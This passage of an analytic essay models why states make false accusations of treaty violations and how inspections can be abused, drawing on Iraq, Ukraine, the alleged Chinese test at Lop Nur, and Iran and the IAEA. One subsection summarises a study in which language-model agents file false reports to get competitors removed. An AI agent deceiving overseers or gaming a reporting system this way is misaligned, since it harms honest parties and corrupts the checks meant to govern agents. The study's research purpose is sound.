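The accuser would still report the alarms in the running example, which are 64% likely to be true, but it would withhold any that were only 12.5% to 46% likely. Ten alarms that were each 30% likely to be true would on average prevent harm of 21, at a cost of 7 in needless inspections. But the accuser would also lose 35 in credibility, so it would never report them to the inspectorate.

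In Morris's model, an honest adviser may say the opposite of what it believes to avoid sounding like a biased one. It may care about its reputation only because it wants others to listen to its good advice in future. If it cares enough about its reputation, its advice carries no information in any equilibrium. An honest state that feared looking like a warmonger might likewise call a rival compliant even after an alarm.

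Morris weighs this loss against two benefits of reputation. Biased advisers who care about their reputation give less biased advice, and listeners can use advisers' records to identify the biased ones. Any of the three effects can be the largest, so a listener may sometimes do better to commit in advance to ignoring the adviser's record.

Less drastically, governments could base the penalty on what the accuser knew at the time. Suppose an inspectorate with good procedures for keeping secrets could examine the intelligence behind a false charge. If it found a genuine alarm, the probability that the accuser was faithful would return to 50%, because both kinds of accuser would have made the charge. If it found none, the accuser would have to be an opportunist. But the accuser chooses what to show and may assemble a justification afterwards, so the inspectorate would need records made before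 the charge.

An accuser can also protect its credibility by stating how confident it is. If it says a warning is 30% likely to be true, an inspection that finds nothing hardly discredits it. Others can check over time whether about three in ten such warnings prove true, although few states make enough serious accusations for this to work well. Privately requesting a visit also helps, because the accuser claims less and so has less to retract. If an accusation proves wrong, governments can reasonably punish the accuser more if it claimed to be certain than if it expressed doubt, even if they can't tell whether it lied.

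### When reputation fails

Reputation can't deter a lie that nobody will ever expose. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, ran an experiment in which a project manager saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and told an investor how many stars there were. The investor decided whether to invest, and then both saw one of the cards, drawn at random. The investment succeeded if the card showed a star. A manager with no stars who announced three was certain to be caught, but one who announced two was safe, because a blank card could have been drawn even if the other two had stars.

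In one version managers met a new investor each time, and in another they kept the same one. Keeping the same investor nearly eliminated the lies most likely to be caught, because investors often refused to invest again with a manager they had caught lying. It had no discernible effect on how often managers told lies that a single card couldn't expose.

An accuser that worries about its reputation may likewise prefer charges that nobody can disprove. The American charge about 22 June 2020 is hard to disprove. That doesn't suggest the charge is false, since a real muffled test would be just as hard to prove, but other governments can't assume that fear of exposure kept Washington honest. With the illustrative figures above, a 10% chance of exposure would deter a false accusation only if the lie gained the accuser less than 0.9.

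Changes of government also make reputation a weaker check on false accusations. A leader who has a 10% chance of losing office each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, in effect has a δ of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Such a leader could lose at most about 4.3 from being exposed, which is less than the gain of 5. A president with two years left would lose at most 1.7. Permanent officials expect to need their credibility for longer, so a charge that career intelligence analysts endorse freely is more believable than one that only politicians make.

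A new government also inherits its predecessor's reputation, which it may not deserve. If it cares less about the treaty than its predecessor did, the predecessor's good record will lead other countries to trust it too much. A bad record could also lead them to ignore accusations from an honest successor.

A large enough gain can outweigh the accuser's loss of reputation. In the example, all of its future credibility is worth 9, so it will make a false accusation that gains it more than 9 even if exposure is certain. A charge that might justify a war or cripple a rival's main industry could easily be worth that much. Reputation is therefore a weaker safeguard against false charges that could lead to drastic action than against routine ones. An agreement could increase the accuser's loss by requiring a bond, but this would also discourage honest warnings unless the agreement treated mistakes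 differently from lies.

Finally, the accuser loses little from exposure if the audience has already taken sides. Its closest allies may support it regardless of the evidence, and its rival's allies may never believe it. Only governments that could still change their minds affect *v*. If they make up a fifth of the audience, *v* might fall from 1 to 0.2, and the accuser would lose at most 1.8 from exposure. Voters at home might even reward a leader for falsely accusing a hated rival. The American claims about Iraq in 2003 and about Russia's plans for Ukraine in 2022 offer an unusually direct test of how long undecided governments remember a false alarm.

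## What does the record of past accusers show?

In 2003 the United States wrongly told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. In 2021 and 2022 it correctly warned that Russia was going to invade Ukraine. In February 2026 it accused China of a secret nuclear test, and other governments still can't tell whether that is true. All three accusations were against rivals, but they differed in how soon anyone else could check them.

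### Iraq: why clean inspections didn't refute the charge

Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme before 1991, so governments that later heard it accused of cheating had reason to start with a probability well above 10% that the accusation was true. UN inspectors then visited sites named by foreign intelligence agencies and found no evidence of cheating at most of them. This should have lowered a government's estimate less if it thought Iraq was good at hiding evidence.

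The running example shows how much it can matter whether people believe that the accused cleans up before inspectors arrive. Suppose that a faithful accuser's charge has raised the probability of a violation to 64%, and that the accuser then names ten sites. If there is a violation, each site has a 50% chance of holding evidence of it, and inspectors find what is there 70% of the time. (These figures are illustrative.) Ten visits that find nothing then reduce the probability of a violation to about 2%. But someone who suspects a cleanup might think inspectors have only a 20% chance, instead of 70%, of finding evidence at a site that held it. After the same ten visits, that person would still think a violation 38% likely.

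A government can therefore keep believing in hidden weapons through many failed searches without any error in logic. If it makes a mistake, the mistake is in its estimate of how well the rival can hide weapons. In Iraq's case, the argument ended only after the invasion, when the United States could search the whole country.

A false charge of this kind can come from bad analysis, motivated presentation, or both. Bad analysis means the intelligence is wrong or analysts misread it. The forged Niger letters are an example, since the governments that passed them on could have made the same checks as the IAEA. Motivated presentation means officials claim more certainty than the analysis supports. In the running example, an honest official with an alarm would say that a violation is 64% likely. An official who called it certain based on the same intelligence would push listeners past the 80% threshold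 for leaving an agreement.

The reputation condition suggests that overstatement is a greater danger than outright lying when the accuser plans to invade. Such an accuser knows that its own troops will find out the truth. If it made the charge while certain that there were no weapons, it would expect to lose all of its future credibility, worth 9 in the earlier illustration, for a gain of 5. If it thought the charge 64% likely to be true but called it certain, it would expect to lose only 36% of 9, or about 3.2. That is less than the gain, so fear of exposure would deter the lie but not the exaggeration. A large enough gain from war would make even the lie worthwhile. This reasoning fits what happened over Iraq, but it can't establish what American officials believed.

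### Ukraine: a forecast that others could check within weeks

Washington's warnings about Ukraine were forecasts, so other governments could check them by waiting a few weeks, without inspectors or access to anyone's secrets. By the reputation condition, this should make a forecast more credible than a charge about hidden weapons, because an accuser that lied would soon lose its credibility.

Even then, a false accusation isn't quite certain to be exposed. If Russia hadn't invaded, Washington could have said that publishing the plan had made Moscow abandon it. That might have been true, and outsiders would have had trouble telling whether it was. But the explanation would have become less believable with each further warning that came to nothing.

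Several European governments, and Kyiv itself, still doubted the warnings. The memory of Iraq may explain why, but a government that fully trusted American intelligence could also have expected no invasion. Suppose a government had thought an invasion only 2% likely before the warnings. A charge from an accuser it considered faithful, with the running example's likelihood ratio of 16, would have raised that to 25%. A charge from an accuser of unknown type would have raised it to only about 3%. The government would have looked sceptical in public in either case, but it would have distrusted the accuser only in the second. To tell the two cases apart, a historian would have to know whether the doubters rejected the intelligence or accepted it and disagreed about what Moscow would do.

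The invasion showed that the forecast was right, but it is less clear how much credibility this should have restored after Iraq. In the version of the running example where opportunists accuse at random half of the time, one exposed false charge cuts the probability that an accuser is faithful from 50% to 9%. One confirmed charge then raises it only to 14%, and it takes five in total to get back to 50%. If opportunists instead accuse after every alarm, a confirmed charge doesn't raise the probability at all, because both kinds of accuser would have made it.

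Under the model, then, a government that stopped trusting the United States in 2003 has little reason to start again in 2022. Many people would find that too harsh, partly because the model treats the accuser as a single player throughout, while the United States changed presidents several times between the two claims.

### Lop Nur: the charge and its purposes

Thomas DiNanno accused China the day after New START, the treaty that had limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, argued that the treaty had constrained the United States while China expanded its arsenal without limits, and called for a new arrangement that included China. He also said that President Trump's phrase about testing "on an equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests.

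The accusation therefore served a purpose besides giving Washington a reason to resume testing. A government that wants China in a treaty has a reason to accuse it of cheating, because an accusation supports the demand for strict verification. But the accusation may also make China less willing to negotiate and the US Senate less willing to ratify an agreement with a state that Washington has called a cheat.

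China had something to gain from testing, which raises the prior probability that it did. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes that China had conducted only 45 tests before the moratorium and suggests that this gave it a reason to want more. The United States had conducted 1,054 by then.

DiNanno's speech gave no yield for the test of 22 June 2020. His phrase "hundreds of tons" referred to tests he said China was preparing. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, reports an American estimate equivalent to about five tons of conventional explosive. If that was the apparent size of the muffled explosion, the reductions of 20 to 40 times that Liang cites for rock imply a real yield of 100 to 200 tons. The yield could have been 350 tons in a salt dome, where the largest reduction on record is 70 times.

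If the yield was really five tons, the test would have mattered much less. According to the National Academies report that Liang cites, explosions below 100 tons are useful for safety tests and for simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help a state improve its designs and confirm that compact weapons work. Even governments that were sure a test had taken place would want to know which range it fell in when deciding how to respond.

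### What the instruments could and couldn't say

The test-ban organisation's sensors detected two very small events at the minute Washington named. Floyd gave approximate coordinates for both, about 60 km apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) points out that both locations are more than 100 km from the Lop Nur test site. If the coordinates were exact, they would describe two separate events away from the site, whereas DiNanno alleged a single test.

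That would be good evidence for China if the locations were reliable. But the signals were faint, and the Norwegian foundation NORSAR said it couldn't determine the location precisely. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station that recorded the two events as PS23 in Kazakhstan. More recordings from nearby would have helped, but China has restricted data from the monitoring stations on its territory, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026).

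Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reanalysed the network's recordings using a more sensitive method. The standard detector responds to a sudden rise in energy above the background noise. Kitov instead searched for stretches of later recordings with the same shape as the recording of a known past event, which can reveal events about ten times weaker. The method works only for events near the past one, usually within a few kilometres or tens of kilometres.

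The method produced 30 small detections in a large area around the test site from 21 to 23 June 2020, 12 of them on the 22nd. Twenty fell between 06:00 and 15:00 Greenwich Mean Time, which suggested to Kitov that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. He identified no nuclear test, but he knew only the alleged date, not the time. The detections were also automatic, so analysts would still have to confirm them.

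These results help show how easily the match could be a coincidence, which the American charge leaves open. Twenty detections in 27 daytime hours is fewer than one an hour, so a random minute from those hours would have only about a 1% chance of containing one. The match is therefore strong evidence if American analysts had the time from another source before they checked the recordings, but it adds nothing if they took the time from the recordings. In a CNN report carried by KRDO, a former senior US official said that information about the test had been declassified, but outsiders can't tell from a declassified conclusion whether the analysts had the time before they checked the recordings.

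Kitov's timings also fit the most likely innocent explanation, a mining blast. In China, 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time is 5:18 in the afternoon, well within the busy period. The wave pattern that NORSAR found doesn't do much to rule out a mining blast, which is also an explosion. Weitz reports that the US government excluded both an earthquake and a mining blast. The charge therefore depends most on the step from "explosion" to "nuclear explosion", which outsiders can't repeat without seeing the analysis.

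Seismologists could also search using recordings of China's past tests as templates. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which says that recordings of past tests at a known site may let the network detect new ones down to a few tons or less. Kitov's search probably didn't use any from Chinese tests, because he chose his templates from the network's own catalogue, the events he mapped date from 2003 onwards, and China's last acknowledged test was in 1996.

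Satellite images did little to settle whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They don't count this as evidence that China is innocent, because it could have used another part of the site or left nothing visible on the surface. Later construction at Lop Nur is just as ambiguous, since a state might build tunnels for experiments that the treaty allows.

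How easily China could have hidden a nuclear test depends partly on the rock around it. Rodgers and Bermudez say that Lop Nur's salt lake suits muffled explosions, while Liang notes that China's known underground tests there were in granite or other rock. Kitov adds that in hard rock, gas may escape to the surface through cracks and reveal even a quiet explosion. A test in thick salt would have been easier both to muffle and to keep from leaking gas. The charge would be much easier to assess if it were known where in the site the explosion supposedly took place, but the date and time Washington gave don't show that.

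### How others reacted, and what has happened since

By 17 February no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). Yet American officials had met repeatedly with partners, including France and Britain, according to Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), which doesn't say what intelligence they shared. Allies might have stayed quiet because they doubted the charge, had no data of their own, or didn't want to help justify American tests. Their silence is therefore only slight evidence against the charge.

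In September the Wall Street Journal reported confidential discussions between the two governments about China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a CNN report that China raised the idea of reciprocal site visits before the United States requested them. If so, the American request is weaker evidence to other governments that Washington believed its own accusation, and China's offer counts slightly in its favour. It counts only slightly because the discussions covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and a laboratory tour wouldn't show what happened in a tunnel in 2020.

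On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect muffled nuclear explosions. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026) adds that the Energy Department will use the data to validate its models and refine its detection algorithms. A government would want such an experiment whether it believed China was hiding tests or only feared that it might be. The United States had run similar experiments between 2021 and 2023, before it accused China.

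The experiment suggests that American scientists were still improving the tools for recognising this kind of explosion more than six years after the one they said they had recognised. That wouldn't matter much if the charge rested mainly on other intelligence, which it could. If the United States published the results, seismologists elsewhere could use them to re-examine the 2020 recordings. A false charge would then be more likely to be exposed, which would make the accusation more credible under the reputation condition. As of December 2026, no public evidence had settled the question.

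### Does credibility belong to the state, the government or the claim?

American statements about Chinese testing have changed with the administration. In August 2019, under Trump, the State Department's annual compliance report said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018. The 2020 report mentioned explosive containment chambers and extensive excavation at Lop Nur. The next report, issued under Biden, covered 2020, the year of the alleged test. It still raised concerns about the site but left out some of the earlier allegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. No U.S. administration directly accused China of breaking the test ban until 2026.

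How much this silence should count depends on what the earlier government knew and how willing it was to speak. Suppose both governments saw the same intelligence, the earlier one never accused without an alarm, and the later one was equally likely to be a faithful or an opportunist accuser. With the running example's other illustrative numbers, the probability of a violation, given the earlier silence and the later accusation, is as follows.

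| Share of alarms the earlier government kept quiet about | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 10% |
| Nine-tenths | 15% |

The later charge alone would have raised the probability to 16%. If the earlier government kept quiet about half of its alarms, its silence exactly offsets the charge, and the probability stays at the prior. That government might have kept quiet, for example, to protect a source or preserve the moratorium, and it could have put the evidence in a classified annex.

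The intelligence may also have changed. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the experiments of 2021 to 2023 could have helped analysts interpret the 2020 data, which would explain why DiNanno was so much more definite than the earlier reports. If so, the silence means little. But DiNanno also spoke after Trump's announcement about testing, so a political explanation fits the timing equally well. Records of when analysts reached their conclusion would help show which explanation is right.

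An agency may keep its credibility longer than a government. According to *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020), a State Department bureau prepares the compliance report with input from the intelligence agencies. If career analysts write to the same standard under every president, a change in their wording is more informative than a change in a minister's speech. In Geneva, DiNanno referred to the annual report when he charged that Russia had tested, but presented the charge against China as a new revelation. An assessment from the intelligence agencies themselves would be more credible, unless other governments suspected that politicians had chosen the analysts.

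The type of claim matters even if every official is honest, because an agency may be good at seeing an army prepare to invade and poor at telling whether a closed building contains weapons. Suppose a faithful accuser's intelligence on hidden weapons raises false alarms in 20% of compliant cases instead of 5%. Its charge would then raise the probability of a violation from 10% to 31%, instead of to 64%. Iraq is a good reason to expect more errors in claims about hidden programmes, but a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast based on troop movements. Likewise, the success over Ukraine does little to support a claim about a five-ton signal in the desert.

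Unlike the other two cases, Lop Nur also involves a dispute about definitions. Liang writes that the negotiators of the test ban all understood it to prohibit any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez, however, write that the treaty has no agreed definition of a test and that the line is technically hard to draw. They also raise the possibility of an accident. In 1957 an American safety test unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons. So even if a small nuclear explosion did take place, as Washington says, Washington could be wrong to infer that China had decided to cheat.

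### What three cases can't prove

The three cases are a biased sample because they were chosen from famous accusations. One led to a war, one predicted a war, and one may help to end a moratorium on nuclear testing. Routine accusations that turned out to be true, or that everyone forgot, are missing. The record also leaves out false charges that nobody could disprove. We know the charge against Iraq was false because an army occupied the country and searched it, but few accused states are ever searched that thoroughly.

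All three also come from one state with unusually large intelligence services, so they are weak evidence of how other governments make accusations. They cannot show how much the memory of Iraq affected later judgements, because nobody can observe how Europe would have received the warnings about Ukraine if the charge against Iraq had been true or had never been made.

A list of accusations also doesn't show how often the accuser stayed silent about rivals that were complying. In the reputation model, that silence is the main way an accuser earns trust.

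## How are accusations and inspections used as weapons?

In the models so far, a false charge pays only if other governments act on it. But a charge can hurt a rival even if hardly anyone believes it, and an inspection can hurt a rival even if it finds nothing. Let *H* be what the accuser gains from the accusation or the inspection itself, whether or not the accused is guilty. If others will act on its word, the accuser now does better to accuse when

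*H* + *G* + *q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

As before, *q* is the probability the accuser assigns to a violation, *G* its gain whenever others act against its rival, *B* its benefit from stopping a real violation, and *L* its loss when others punish a rival that was complying. With the earlier illustrative figures and no alarm, the left side without *H* is about 4.5 and the right side about 9.8. An accuser whose *H* is above about 5.3 will allege a violation whether or not its intelligence raises an alarm. Its accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of a violation stays at 10%.

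Outsiders rarely know *H*. If *H* were spread evenly from 0 to 10 across accusers, 47% of accusers would have an *H* above the limit, and an accusation from one whose *H* is unknown would raise the probability of a violation to only about 17%.

Governments can usually discourage false charges by ignoring them, because *G* then disappears. They can't remove all of *H* this way, since it has three sources and one of them needs no response from anyone:

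- **Disruption.** Inspectors interrupt work, and staff have to prepare for them and answer their questions. Switching off computing clusters during an investigation, which Baker and colleagues suggest for extreme cases, could cost a leading AI developer its lead.
- **Secrets.** What inspectors see or record may reach the accuser's intelligence services. Clearing the accused afterwards doesn't give it its secrets back.
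- **Standing.** The accused has to answer a public charge, and some people will believe it anyway. Repeated unfounded complaints can also discredit a treaty's procedures, which suits a state that would like to be free of the treaty.

A large *H* also makes tips less useful, because an accuser that wants secrets may name the site it most wants to see instead of the most suspicious one.

### A small experiment with AI agents

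In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) observed accusations of this kind among agents run by language models. The agents competed in one of three simulated settings: marketing products on social media, running chatbot services, or fishing in a shared lake. Each agent received rules and could report others for breaking them. In the simplest version, any report immediately removed the named agent, which earned nothing from then on. An agent could therefore eliminate a competitor with a false report and lose nothing itself.

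Half of the agents were meant to behave well and half to behave badly. Ye and Steinhardt prompted some of the bad agents to win at all costs, in some cases adding hints or instructions to abuse the reporting system, and trained others on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and they ran every version eight times.

In marketing and chatbots, false reports made up a much larger share of the badly trained agents' reports than of the good agents' reports. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the test with a second model, most of the bad agents' reports in these two settings were false. The system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones, scoring 1.33 in marketing and 1.10 in chatbots on a scale where random removals would score 1.

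In fishing it scored 3.14, because the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that a marketer gains from the removal of any competitor, guilty or not, while an agent that fishes gains most from the removal of those that overfish. In the terms used above, *H* mattered most in the first two settings and *B* in the third. Their explanation can't be complete, because agents told only to win at all costs also made many false reports in fishing.

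The experiment shows that agents can start making false accusations to gain an advantage without being trained or told to. It is weak evidence about states, however. Ye and Steinhardt created the bad agents and chose how many there would be, so the results can't show how often real rivals accuse each other falsely. Governments also have allies, face retaliation, need to stay credible for longer than 15 rounds, and can't eliminate a rival with a single report.

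### Spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

In the 1990s the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons. Iraq had long accused it of serving American intelligence, and in January 1999 the United States admitted that this was partly true. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that US officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the weapons search. They denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

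The Clinton administration also confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages from the security services. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites a Washington Post report that the United States gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts of the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Some overlap between intelligence on Iraq's weapons and intelligence on its president's security was hard to avoid, because the same services hid the weapons and protected him.

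The Post and the Boston Globe went further, reporting that the information had helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. In March 1999 the Post described a separate operation, in which American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's video equipment to listen to Iraqi commanders. This operation had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM didn't know about it. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that the White House and State Department refused to comment directly, while Butler and his predecessor denied knowing about it. The evidence for this operation is weaker than for the first because it comes from unnamed officials.

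The United States may not have gained much. A senior intelligence official told Time that the information "helped us only moderately". The damage to the inspectorate was probably greater, although the scandal didn't cause inspections to break down. Iraq had already banned them in August 1998, and the inspectors had left before the December strikes. But the reports of spying made inspections harder to restart. Diplomats said the system now had less chance of surviving (Crossette 1999, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*). Butler announced in February that he wouldn't seek another term, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition.

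A UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. This would weaken the inspectors' ties to national intelligence agencies, but those governments employ many of the people who can recognise a secret weapons programme.

### Iran's charges against the IAEA

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The next day Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States later joined the attacks. In early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran's parliament accused the IAEA of giving intelligence to Israel and the United States that helped them attack nuclear facilities and key personnel, according to Iran International. A senior lawmaker claimed that searches kept finding microchips in inspectors' shoes (Iran International, *UN nuclear inspectors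 hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges*, 2025).

Some Iranian officials claimed less. In letters that the IAEA circulated in July, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of inaction and complicity in the attacks, but not of passing on secrets. By November 2026 Eslami was also making that charge, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

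There is little public evidence that IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi followed Israeli orders. In June 2025 Iran released documents that it said proved he had, but Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* found that those published by then were mainly the personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the agency and didn't appear to deal directly with Grossi.

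Neither side disputes that, after inspecting the Fordow enrichment plant on 14 May 2025, IAEA inspectors took several pages describing parts of its interior to Vienna instead of leaving them at the agency's office in the plant. In its September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency called this a regrettable oversight and said that it had returned the pages on 26 May and that they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran barred the two inspectors involved, which the agency considered unjustified because there had been no breach of confidentiality.

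Grossi called the accusation that the agency had helped Israel "lies". According to The Jerusalem Post (2025), he said the sites were publicly well known, as was much of what happened inside them. This is a good answer to the claim that Israel needed the agency to find the sites, but a weaker one to the claim about key personnel. No inspectorate can prove that none of its staff ever leaked anything.

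Iran's accusation gives it a reason to keep inspectors out, even if the accusation is false. But its fear of attack is well founded. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The distrust is mutual. According to NDTV, the agency found that Iran had collected confidential IAEA documents, a finding Iran dismissed as "slanderous".

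### Why an innocent state may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that openness sufficient to prove compliance may also make a state easier to attack. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Let τ be the probability that monitoring detects a secret effort to arm in a given period, λ the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, and *k* its cost. Let *W* be what the state gains by arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished, and *S* what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Leaving out the discount for delay, the state has no reason to cheat secretly if

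[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *W* − *k*

The bracketed term is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the effort succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons or because monitoring detects it first. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying. For example, if λ is 10%, *k* is 0.5, *S* is 5 and *W* is 30, monitoring must detect at least 44% of secret efforts. If *W* is 40 instead, it must detect at least 67%.

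Openness also has an upper limit. As well as revealing whether a state is arming, monitoring may show where its forces are, how weak they are or how its leader travels. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement, so the other state won't open up that far. If this limit is a τ of 60%, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second, even though both states would be better off with one.

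Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq, which had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam. Almost all the obstructed visits were to his palaces or to sites linked to the organisation that protected him. That pattern alone proves little, because the same organisation was also responsible for hiding weapons. Better evidence comes from captured recordings in which Saddam and senior officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

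Other states have had different secrets to protect. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Limits on armies or air forces would have required inspections, and the powers never agreed on any. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might also have identified targets for bombing.

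An innocent state will refuse an inspection if it would lose more from exposing its secrets (say, 6) than from the sanctions and suspicion that follow a refusal (say, 5). The accuser often gains from what the state loses, so the demands with the largest *H* tend to be the ones that an innocent state is most likely to reject. An accuser looking for a pretext can exploit this by demanding access that it knows its rival can't safely give. How much suspicion a refusal deserves therefore depends on what else the site might reveal.

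An inspectorate should also count the harm to an innocent state when it decides whether to act. In the running example, exposed secrets might raise the harm of a needless inspection from 1 to 3, compared with 7 for a missed one. The probability of cheating needed to justify an inspection would then rise from 12.5% to 30%, so the 16% probability after an accusation from an accuser of unknown type would no longer be enough.

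### Managed access

Under managed access, the accused lets inspectors in but shields secrets unrelated to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows an inspected state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to chemicals relevant to the treaty. Inspectors may also pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

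The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows why both sides might accept such limits. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Washington later proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this plan, but thought the plan would still detect enough.

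Soviet political leaders came to conclude that their military objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. A state that says it needs to shield something may therefore truly want secrecy but give a false reason for it.

Shielding makes violations harder to detect. Suppose it lowers the chance that inspectors at the right site find a violation from 70% to 40% (an illustrative figure). If an accuser of unknown type makes a charge and the visit finds nothing, the probability of a violation falls from 16% to about 10%, instead of to 5%. Deterring a state that expects a visit to the right site also takes a larger penalty, at least 1.5 times the gain from cheating instead of 0.43 times. Repeating the visit helps only if the accused can't cover the same cabinet every time.

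A find is still strong evidence and raises the probability of cheating to 88%. And if the accused would refuse full access, the choice is between managed access, with its 40% chance of detection, and no visit at all. In the example above, a state that would lose 6 from full access might lose only 2 from managed access. It would then let the inspectors in, since it would lose 5 by refusing.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

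Managed access can protect secrets, but it doesn't help against accusations meant to damage a rival's standing. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia said it had found evidence of American-funded military biological programmes there. Ukraine and the United States denied the claim. Albania, France and the United States feared that Russia was preparing a pretext to use biological or chemical weapons, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022).

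The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate that could have investigated Russia's charge against Ukraine. The UN's disarmament office repeatedly told the Security Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia objected that the office relied on Ukraine's own declarations and couldn't verify them. That was a reasonable argument against treating the UN's statements as proof of innocence, but it wasn't evidence for Russia's charge.

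Russia first used Article V of the convention, which provides for consultation, to call a formal meeting of the parties in September 2022. The meeting could reach a finding only by consensus, and both the accuser and the accused took part, so a finding either way was practically impossible. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that a large majority of the participating states rejected the charges. The only earlier meeting of this kind was held in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of spreading crop-eating insects over the island, and it was just as inconclusive.

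On 24 October Russia lodged a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI, which no state had used in the convention's 47 years. It attached a draft resolution to create a commission of all fifteen Council members that would report by 30 November. Russia and the United States would both have had seats, but Ukraine would not.

The resolution needed nine votes but received two, from Russia and China, on 2 November. France, Britain and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records members' reasons. Mexico said that Russia hadn't provided the evidence the convention requires and that a commission couldn't realistically report within 28 days. Norway found it "deeply problematic" that the state making the complaint had also drafted the resolution. China said that some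 of Russia's questions remained unanswered and that a fair investigation could address them.

Russia's request for an investigation is much weaker evidence that it believed its own charge than such a request usually is, because Russia would have helped to judge the complaint. It also apparently ignored requests to explain how the commission would work, and the evidence it submitted had already failed to persuade most states in Geneva.

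If the charge was meant to discredit Ukraine and the United States with other governments, the vote suggests that it largely failed. The vote doesn't show how the charge affected the Russian public or sympathetic audiences abroad. The charge may have done more harm to the convention. According to Arms Control Law, several developing countries worried that such accusations could discredit the peaceful biological projects the convention encourages. Several Council members also said that a state that fails to convince one formal meeting should bring new evidence to the next. Such a rule would make it harder to repeat a false charge, but it would also block an honest accuser whose best evidence is too secret to show.

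## Can rules make false accusations costly without silencing true ones?

A treaty can penalize false accusations and make them harder to repeat. It can require the accuser to post a bond, which the accuser loses if inspectors don't uphold the accusation. It can also limit how many inspections each state may request, or let the other parties block abusive requests and punish the states that make them. These measures all deter some honest accusers too.

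### How large should a bond be?

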